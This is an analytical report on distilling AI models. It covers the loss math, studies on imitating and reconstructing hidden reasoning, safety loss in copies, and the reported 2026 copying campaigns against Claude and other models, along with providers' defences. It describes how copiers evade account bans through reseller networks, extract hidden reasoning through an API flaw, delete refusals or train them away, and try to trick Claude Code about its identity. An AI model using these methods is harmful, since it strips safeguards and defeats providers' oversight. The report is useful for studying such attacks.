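Let p(y|x) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y|x) the student's probability for the same answer. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

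KL(p‖q) = sum over all answers y of p(y|x) × [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

The divergence between the two models is zero when the student gives each answer the same probability as the teacher does, and it grows when the student gives low probability to the teacher's most likely answers. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to minimise the average divergence over a set of prompts. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to this divergence and to matching a set of reference answers.

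Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. If the API returns token probabilities, a customer learns all three of the teacher's numbers from one request.

Most customers see only the text, but they can pursue the same goal. In the formula, log p(y|x) doesn't depend on the student, so training can't change it. What remains is the average of −log q(y|x) over answers that the teacher actually gives, and a customer can estimate this from N saved answers:

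loss = −(1/N) × sum of log q(yᵢ|xᵢ), for i from 1 to N

This is the negative log-likelihood, the ordinary loss in fine-tuning. With enough samples, it leads to the same student as the KL divergence. Hiding token probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but not impossible. In the example above, a customer who sees one word at a time would need about 400 samples to estimate the 20% probability to within roughly two percentage points. In practice, a copier spreads requests over many different prompts, because the student can combine what it learns from similar ones.

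Both formulas average over the prompts the copier chose, and neither specifies how the student should respond to other prompts. Many of the strengths and weaknesses of copied models follow from this.

### Style, knowledge and narrow skills

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that they performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of text. Most of the text came from ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online, so the team got a broad training set without sending those requests to OpenAI.

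Raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students were no better than before, and sometimes worse. The students had learned ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a LLaMA model that hadn't been trained on ChatGPT's answers also used a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. The students also copied ChatGPT's confident tone, which helped to hide their mistakes from the raters.

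Copying a narrow skill worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on the test from 20% to 27%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training instead on the much larger set of general conversations lowered LLaMA's score from 20% to 15%.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it already knows, and that a better base model helps far more than additional imitation data. They also wrote that a group whose base model is as good as its rival's can easily copy the rival's behaviour, and open-weight base models have improved enormously since LLaMA's release in 2023. Their result therefore doesn't show that distillation is harmless, although some people read it that way. The researchers' success with 6,000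 examples is also a problem for quotas, because a copier who wants only one skill may stay below a limit that would stop someone trying to copy everything.

### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

The 2023 students learned from finished answers, whereas later ones could also learn from reasoning traces. For example, a problem might ask how far a man drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. From the answer alone, the student learns only to produce 999,000 miles. A trace shows that a year has three four-month periods, that 37,000 × 3 is 111,000, and that 111,000 × 9 is 999,000. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, and the student can reuse the steps on other problems.

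The log q(y|x) term in the loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer, so the student gets a few corrections from a bare answer of a few tokens and several thousand from a trace of several thousand tokens. The trace also lets the student work in steps, using each intermediate result in the next one. A model that must produce the final number at once has to do all the arithmetic in the computation behind a few tokens.

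A model trained on another model's output can learn much more from its reasoning and answers together than from its answers alone. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on the output of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning is visible. On JEEBench, a test of physics, chemistry and mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.3% beforehand, 21.6% after training on R1's answers alone, and 43.7% after training on R1's reasoning and answers. Training on answers alone probably lowered the score because it taught the model to skip the working.

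### Reconstructing hidden reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore show customers at most a summary of their models' reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether this is enough. They used questions and traces from an open-weight reasoning model to train a second model to reconstruct a full trace from a question, its answer and a summary. They then used the second model to write traces for 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, and trained student models on the answers and reconstructed traces.

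The reconstructed traces may not match what GPT-5.4 mini wrote. To measure the similarity, the team also tested the method on DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces it could check. Even when the reconstructing model had been trained on a much weaker model's traces, its reconstructions were 81% as long as the real ones and shared about half of their wording.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B and another small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B. Besides JEEBench, the team used MATH500, which consists of competition mathematics. In this table the reconstructing model learned from R1's traces:

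| What the student trained on | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Reconstructed reasoning and GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 52.4% | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning and answers | 59.6% | 72.2% | 43.7% |
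| GPT-5.4 mini itself, for comparison | 91.4% | 91.4% | 85.1% |

Llama scored 42.1% before any training, 16.4% after training on summaries and answers, and 52.4% after training on reconstructed reasoning. The rise from 16.4% to 52.4% is the paper's most striking result, but it exaggerates the student's gain because training on summaries and answers had lowered the starting score. Reconstructed reasoning added about ten points to the untrained model's score and left the student far behind its teacher. A copier would have done better still with R1's traces, which are free.

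R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so the commercial model could add little. But someone copying a frontier model would have only weaker models to learn reconstruction from. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by using traces from a version of R1 with 1.5 billion weights. Qwen then scored 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 19.7% when it trained on the weak model's traces directly. Some of GPT-5.4 mini's ability therefore passed to Qwen, although Qwen scored only three points higher than it had before training. None of the reconstructions improved either student on LiveCodeBench, the paper's main coding test.

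Increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's score on MATH500 from 67.0% to 80.8% when the reconstructing model had learned from R1. Summaries helped but weren't essential, since Llama still reached 47.2% on MATH500 when the reconstruction used only questions and answers. Hiding the summaries too would therefore deprive honest users of an explanation and make copying only somewhat harder.

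In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that students gained some ability even from training directly on commercial models' summaries. This conflicts with the damage that Zhang and colleagues saw and suggests that the effect depends heavily on the student and the training method. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) got models to reveal reasoning that their interface was supposed to hide. Students trained on it scored on average 2.09 times as high as students trained on answers alone, and 96.7% as high as students trained on the true internal traces. The team tested only open-weight models, because commercial providers' terms restrict this kind of extraction, so the result doesn't show how well those providers' protections work.

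The queries themselves are cheap. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, 10,000 of them cost Zhang and colleagues $173.28, or about 1.7 cents each. As an illustration, 16 million exchanges, roughly the number Anthropic has reported for real copying campaigns, would cost about $277,000 at the same rate. Stronger models cost more per token, and long tasks use more tokens. But even at ten times the price, the bill would be about $2.8 million, which is too little on its own to deter a company that trains its own large models.

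### From mathematics problems to agents

Mathematics suits these experiments because the problems are short and a program can check the answers. Many of the abilities that providers most want to protect belong to agents, which work through long tasks by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, trained student models on records of teacher models completing tasks. Each of four teachers supplied 8,100 successful runs on the same tasks, and the team tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The best teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.4%, but its student, Qwen3-32B, scored only 15.5%. The weakest teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 39.3% and produced the best student, which scored 20.6%.

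The likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3.2 had inspected the relevant file or folder before 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude. Claude took fewer steps and often went straight to the right one, so its records contained less of the evidence a weaker model would need to find that step. Even a 32-billion-weight student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek-V3.2's failed runs was slightly better than one trained on Claude's 8,100 successful runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in pure reasoning, where small students can learn more from a weaker model's short explanations than from a frontier model's long ones.

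Small flaws in a copy also matter more when the model is used as an agent. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A teacher that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 78% of such tasks, while a student that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but a student may be bad at this because its training data covers only situations the teacher got into. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) explains that one early deviation can take the student into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes further errors.

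A copier can reduce this problem with on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task and the teacher scores the student's steps. The most direct version needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. OpenAI's API once returned probabilities for customer-supplied text, but no longer does. A copier can still ask a hosted model to grade the student's work in words, which gives less information per request and looks much like ordinary use.

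Student models do pick up some of how their teachers work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-weight student trained on its coding runs, and found that the student used the teacher's full range of action types. This is a little like how the 2023 student models imitated ChatGPT's lists, and the student may not use those actions as well as its teacher does.

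These experiments show that a model can learn useful skills from another model's text, even when the provider has removed the reasoning. The agent results suggest that a few thousand answers are not enough to turn a small open model into a frontier agent. However, the experiments don't set an upper limit on what a well-funded developer could achieve with a much larger base model, millions of exchanges and its own reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Such a developer would not need a complete copy, because it could use another company's model to fill particular gaps in its own. The experiments with narrow skills suggest that distillation works best for this purpose.

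### Why a copy can lose the safeguards

A copy never includes the provider's classifiers and account monitoring, which stay on the provider's servers.

A student model could learn to refuse requests if its training data included the teacher's refusals. The data will contain none if the copier asks only harmless questions, and a copier who does receive refusals can delete them before training. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers can also weaken any safety training the student already had, even when those answers are harmless.

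Budathoki and colleagues measured this weakening in three small open-weight students that had already learned to refuse. After distillation on everyday instructions, one student complied with 51% of the harmful requests in a safety test, up from 16%. On another test, compliance rose from 12% to 40% in the second student and from 18% to 31% in the third. When the training examples were in a different format, two of the three students stayed close to their original levels. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, without a teacher, weakened refusals about as much in two of the students, so much of the loss seems to come from further training in general.

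Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a general open-weight model (the student) on 25,000 harmless answers from a medical model (the teacher) for about $12. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful test prompts, up from 46% before this training. However, the test had only 50 prompts, and the teacher failed 66% of them. The result is good evidence that the student became less safe, but only weak evidence of what a well-protected teacher would pass on.

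The same difficulty affects the many studies of models distilled from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own paper, rates R1's safety as moderate. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a distilled model less safe than the original model in every safety test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a small loss. Distilled models correctly identified risky content 74.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for their base models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests one possible cause. Whether a small model distilled from R1 refused depended on its opening sentence, perhaps because it had learned the form of R1's deliberation without the full function.

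Some evidence, however, suggests that a copy can inherit some of the original model's safety behavior. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, which included some refusals, and learned to decline requests in a similar way. The answers came from real conversations. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports mixed effects in distilled models. Toxic output on ordinary prompts rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.3%, and stereotyped answers roughly doubled, but in one test the share of answers that leaked private data fell from 22% to 5%.

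Including refusals in the training data does not guarantee that the student will be safe, though. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after training on a teacher's safe refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that students remained less safe than their teachers even when trained on the teachers' reasoning about safety, and traces part of the problem to behavior retained from the students' base models. *DART* (2026), which studies how models treat demographic groups, reports a student that learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

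There is fairly strong evidence that distillation often makes small student models less safe, although the loss ranges from a couple of percentage points to more than 30. It is much less certain whether a large student would learn a heavily safeguarded frontier model's refusals. The copier's intentions probably matter more than either effect. Responsible developers can add safety training after distillation, which raised the distilled models' accuracy from 74.0% to 83.1% in the Chinese tests, well above the base models. But a malicious copier can leave refusals out of the training data or train them away later.

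Safeguards on a model do not fully prevent others from copying its dangerous abilities. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field.

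## What do the known copying campaigns show?

Most laboratory experiments on distillation trained a student model on between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of answers, while the campaigns that American AI companies reported in 2026 involved millions. The reports show fairly clearly how copiers get past controls on individual accounts, but they give much less information about what the copiers gained.

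### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Grounds for naming the company |
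|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
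| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot check the matches. But the claims are specific enough that a company that had never used Claude could deny them, and Anthropic would be embarrassed if records later proved it wrong.

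The three campaigns had different aims. DeepSeek's was small. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against set criteria, and a developer can use such scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks these answers were meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot targeted many more skills and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

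Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A copier that can switch that fast will keep coming back for each new model, so stopping one campaign does little more than delay the copying.

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is more exchanges than in the three earlier campaigns combined. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators wanted Claude's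 software engineering and agentic reasoning capabilities. The traffic continued for six weeks after the White House publicly condemned such campaigns in a memo dated 23 April.

### Why banning accounts does little

Anthropic says the copiers bought access from resellers, which hold thousands of accounts with Anthropic and with the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. A reseller spreads each customer's requests across its accounts. Anthropic can see the accounts but has no dealings with the customer behind them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated requests from its other customers, which made the copying harder to spot.

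In a network of that size, an average account carries 0.005% of the traffic. If Anthropic closed 1,000 accounts in a day, the network would lose 5% of its capacity until the reseller opened new ones. Bans raise the reseller's costs, since each replacement needs a payment method and has to pass whatever checks apply, but they don't remove the reseller or reveal who the real customer was.

Limits on each account have a similar problem. The three February campaigns totaled about 16.55 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 690 each. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so this average can't be converted to a daily rate. The Alibaba figures work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, and a programmer working with a coding agent could easily send more than that in a morning.

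A limit of 50 exchanges a day would therefore not affect the average account in the Alibaba campaign, but it would restrict many honest customers. To halve the campaign's volume, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about 13 exchanges a day, and the operators could have responded by doubling the number of accounts. Smaller projects are even harder to limit. Gudibande and colleagues copied a narrow skill with 6,000 examples, which only nine accounts could collect at 690 exchanges each.

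The number of exchanges per account did vary widely. Anthropic attributes "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot, so if there were fewer than 1,000, each averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. The other accounts would then have averaged roughly 550 to 570 each. Limits might therefore have slowed Moonshot without doing much about MiniMax.

Some of the fraudulent accounts came through schemes meant to widen access. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up offers. It has since tightened the checks on all three in response to the resellers' fraud, which means more paperwork for students and small companies.

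### What OpenAI, Google and the US agencies add

OpenAI had complained eleven days before Anthropic did. In a memo to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new, disguised ways of getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

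On 30 September, OpenAI published a report on a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models, part of which it attributed to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. Separate accusations from two companies lend the claim some support, but they may not be fully independent, because Anthropic had named Moonshot seven months earlier and the two companies share information about such attacks.

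Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning traces. It did not name anyone responsible, but said that such attempts come from researchers and private companies all over the world. Copying is evidently not limited to Chinese actors, although the largest reported campaigns were Chinese.

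In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reach the models directly, through cloud providers, through services that combine many models behind one interface, and through Chinese resellers known as "transfer stations". When one route closes, their software switches to another. They also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

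The agencies' account of the copying also includes other conduct. They write that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write and check MiniMax's own software, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Using Claude as a programmer may break Anthropic's rules, but a MiniMax model learns from this only if MiniMax trains it on the results.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is poor evidence for this, because it reflects how much the companies wanted the data and how cheaply they could get it, and a laboratory may buy a lot of data that helps it only a little.

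### What Chinese documents show

The best evidence from outside the affected companies comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents show that distillation is moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies are building software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

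Some of the copying was done openly. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-weight Qwen model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for the company's smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several agents to train a smaller model to do the same job.

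A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams short of computing power because they can pay for an American model to solve a hard problem once, keep the answer, and train on it as often as they like. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to use American models.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on a separate set of papers and finds that some researchers, many with ties to the military or defence industry, have worked on distilling models without being detected.

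These reviews establish that Chinese developers train on American models' answers and say so openly. They do not confirm the alleged fake accounts or the numbers of exchanges. The projects Reuters describes are also much smaller than the alleged campaigns. The 5,000 answers from o1 amount to about 0.04% of the exchanges attributed to MiniMax.

### China's reply

The Chinese commerce ministry rejected the agencies' advisory the day after it appeared. Its spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, that the advisory gave no evidence for its accusations.

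The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba declined to comment on Anthropic's letter and did not respond to Reuters in November. The accused firms had not answered the American companies' claims by 20 July, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. Nobody has therefore publicly contested Anthropic's details about particular accounts and staff, but silence isn't an admission, particularly when a denial could be used in an American court or a sanctions hearing.

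Beijing also argues that American companies do the same thing. In July, it accused them of training on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, is a clear example. According to Asia Times, it modelled the architecture of its Inkling model largely on DeepSeek-V3 and began the later stages of Inkling's training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

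The comparison describes the technique fairly, since Thinking Machines did distil another company's model. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, and Thinking Machines disclosed the distillation when it launched Inkling. The complaint against the Chinese companies is that they used false identities and broke terms of service. Americans can answer Beijing well by objecting to that fraud, but not by objecting to distillation itself.

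Critics in the United States pointed to a different double standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on pirated books. That may make Anthropic less deserving of sympathy, but it doesn't affect whether its account of the campaigns is true.

### Problems with the official evidence

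Nearly all the numbers come from companies that lose money when others copy their models, or from a government that wants to restrict Chinese AI. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argued for them in its February post. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic heavily championed the investigation into Chinese distillation, so the agencies' conclusions should not count as wholly independent confirmation of the companies' earlier claims.

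The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, but at least eight of the 12 models came out after R1, among them Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

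The charitable explanation is that they meant the whole R1 and V3 series, since DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions under those names through 2025. This would explain most of the list, but not the models released after mid-2025. Even so, the original R1 is the model that alarmed American investors and politicians, and most of the models on the list are not evidence of how DeepSeek made it.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Training on its outputs requires no fraudulent account, and OpenAI was not trying to restrict access to them. This suggests that the agencies listed every American model they found in Moonshot's data or code, whether or not its use was permitted.

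Another claim is that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June, and Moonshot released Kimi-K3 in the middle of July. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for part of those five weeks to comply with the US export order. Moonshot may well have gathered data in the time available, given how quickly MiniMax changed targets, but it could have used that data only in the last stages of Kimi-K3's training.

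These flaws don't disprove that the campaigns happened, but they are good reasons to trust Anthropic's specific claims about its own traffic more than the agencies' general claims about how Chinese models were developed.

### Looking for Claude in Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2

US officials accused Moonshot of theft after it released Kimi-K3 in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the charge, some of whom pointed to the model's technical innovations. The following month, a team with no stake in either company examined the models for evidence.

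In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) obtained hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol through a flaw that the providers have since fixed. An appendix compares these traces with the behaviour of several open-weight models, including Kimi-K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, because a model trained on Claude's reasoning might respond unusually strongly to a few words of it.

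In the first test, the team started Kimi-K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Opus's trace for the same problem, which was four or five tokens in the published examples. Kimi-K3 then wrote the rest of its reasoning and the whole answer itself. The team scored the answer by how many sequences of one to three tokens it shared with Opus's answer, so a higher score means closer wording. They used Inkling as a control.

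| Model and type of problem | Score without Opus's opening words | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3, science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi-K3, other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Kimi-K3's answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems, while Inkling's hardly changed. When the two models received each other's opening words instead, neither moved significantly towards the other, so Kimi-K3 does not simply imitate whatever it is given.

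The second test asked whether the models had memorised Opus's text. If a model has probability p of producing a particular passage, its chance of producing it at least once in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and it needs very roughly 1/p attempts to have a good chance. Given only the problem, Kimi-K3 would need about 10 billion attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that none of the models had memorised the reasoning word for word in any practical sense.

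Opus's visible answers were much easier to reproduce. Given Opus's full reasoning, Kimi-K3 needed about 100,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of the answer, GLM-5.2 needed about 10 million, and Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed more than 100 trillion. On ten problems from a mathematics competition, Kimi-K3 could match 16 tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer in about 100 attempts using only its own reasoning, while every other model needed far more.

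A third test trained a simple program to tell two models' reasoning apart by style. Given one trace from GLM-5.2 and one from Opus, the program correctly identified which was which 99% of the time. After GLM-5.2 received four words of Opus's reasoning, accuracy fell to 94%. For Kimi-K3, accuracy fell from 99% to 97%. The phrases the models picked up were mostly mannerisms, such as "hmm let me reconsider".

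These last effects are small, and one of the controls makes them harder to interpret. Four opening words from Kimi-K2.5, an older Moonshot model, brought Kimi-K3 down to 96%, slightly nearer to Opus than Opus's own words had. Kimi-K2.5 may itself have learned from Claude, which would fit Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign. Alternatively, Kimi-K3 may have a Claude-like manner that several kinds of opening can bring out.

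Panfilov and colleagues call their findings "suggestive but inconclusive" and say they cannot establish distillation. They had few traces, could not collect more once the providers had fixed the flaw, and had to run some of the models through hosting companies whose set-ups they didn't control. Claude's answers are also widespread on the public internet, so a developer could pick up its style by training on web pages or on the output of another model that had learned from Claude. The traces are roughly what one would expect if Moonshot ran the campaign that Anthropic describes, but they would look much the same if it had instead trained on enough of Claude's published text.

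### How much did the Chinese models gain?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The most careful independent estimate is in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in which a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3 responds to Anthropic's February post. It dismisses the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek as too few to matter and probably the work of a small team. Moonshot and MiniMax together collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since Olmo 3's own set of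 example answers for fine-tuning came to 20 billion tokens. However, the total depends on the exchange length, which is a guess.

Even so, Interconnects doubts that distillation was crucial. Turning another model's answers into useful training data is a research problem, and some teacher models make their students worse. The best models now depend on long reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power, and a teacher can't do it for the student. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher whose company, Zyphra, also uses distillation, likewise argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

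A teacher can contribute somewhat more to that later stage than this argument implies. Anthropic says that copiers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek had it grade answers. A good starting point also matters, because a model that never solves a hard task gets no reward and learns nothing from it.

Having less computing power gives the Chinese companies a strong motive to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.AI) combined. Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. That is very likely true, but it is a much weaker claim than the agencies' "critical core", and the insiders who spoke to Reuters would presumably accept it.

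The quality of the copies is also in dispute. The White House memo in April said that models built through unauthorised distillation appear comparable to the original only on selected tests and do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer reliably true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that the newer GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking.

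If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, Z.AI reached that level within six months of the announcement of Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations could use. Z.AI may have learned a good deal from American models on general sale, and the agencies say it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. But its developers would still have had to make much of the remaining progress themselves, and tighter control of accounts would not have prevented that.

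## Do defences against copying work, and what do they cost honest users?

Defences against distillation have made copying slower and more expensive, but no provider has shown that they stop it. Some defences aim to keep copiers from collecting answers, while others make the answers less useful as training data. All of them put some burden on honest customers, whom a provider often can't tell apart from copiers.

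### Finding copiers in the traffic

A single request rarely reveals copying, so providers look for patterns across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with far more traffic than their price suggests, and traffic on the scale of a large company.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August, describes how the company defends against copying. It uses metadata to find accounts that belong to reseller networks, then tries to identify the organisation behind them so it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It has also built classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and it blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to a campaign. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can ask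 the customer for identification, and it bans those who don't provide it.

These methods clearly find campaigns. Since February, Anthropic has attributed new ones to seven Chinese developers. There is much less evidence that they do so in time. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba's operators between May and July. When it banned their first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved to a second. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the public reports that providers probably detect distillation only in hindsight.

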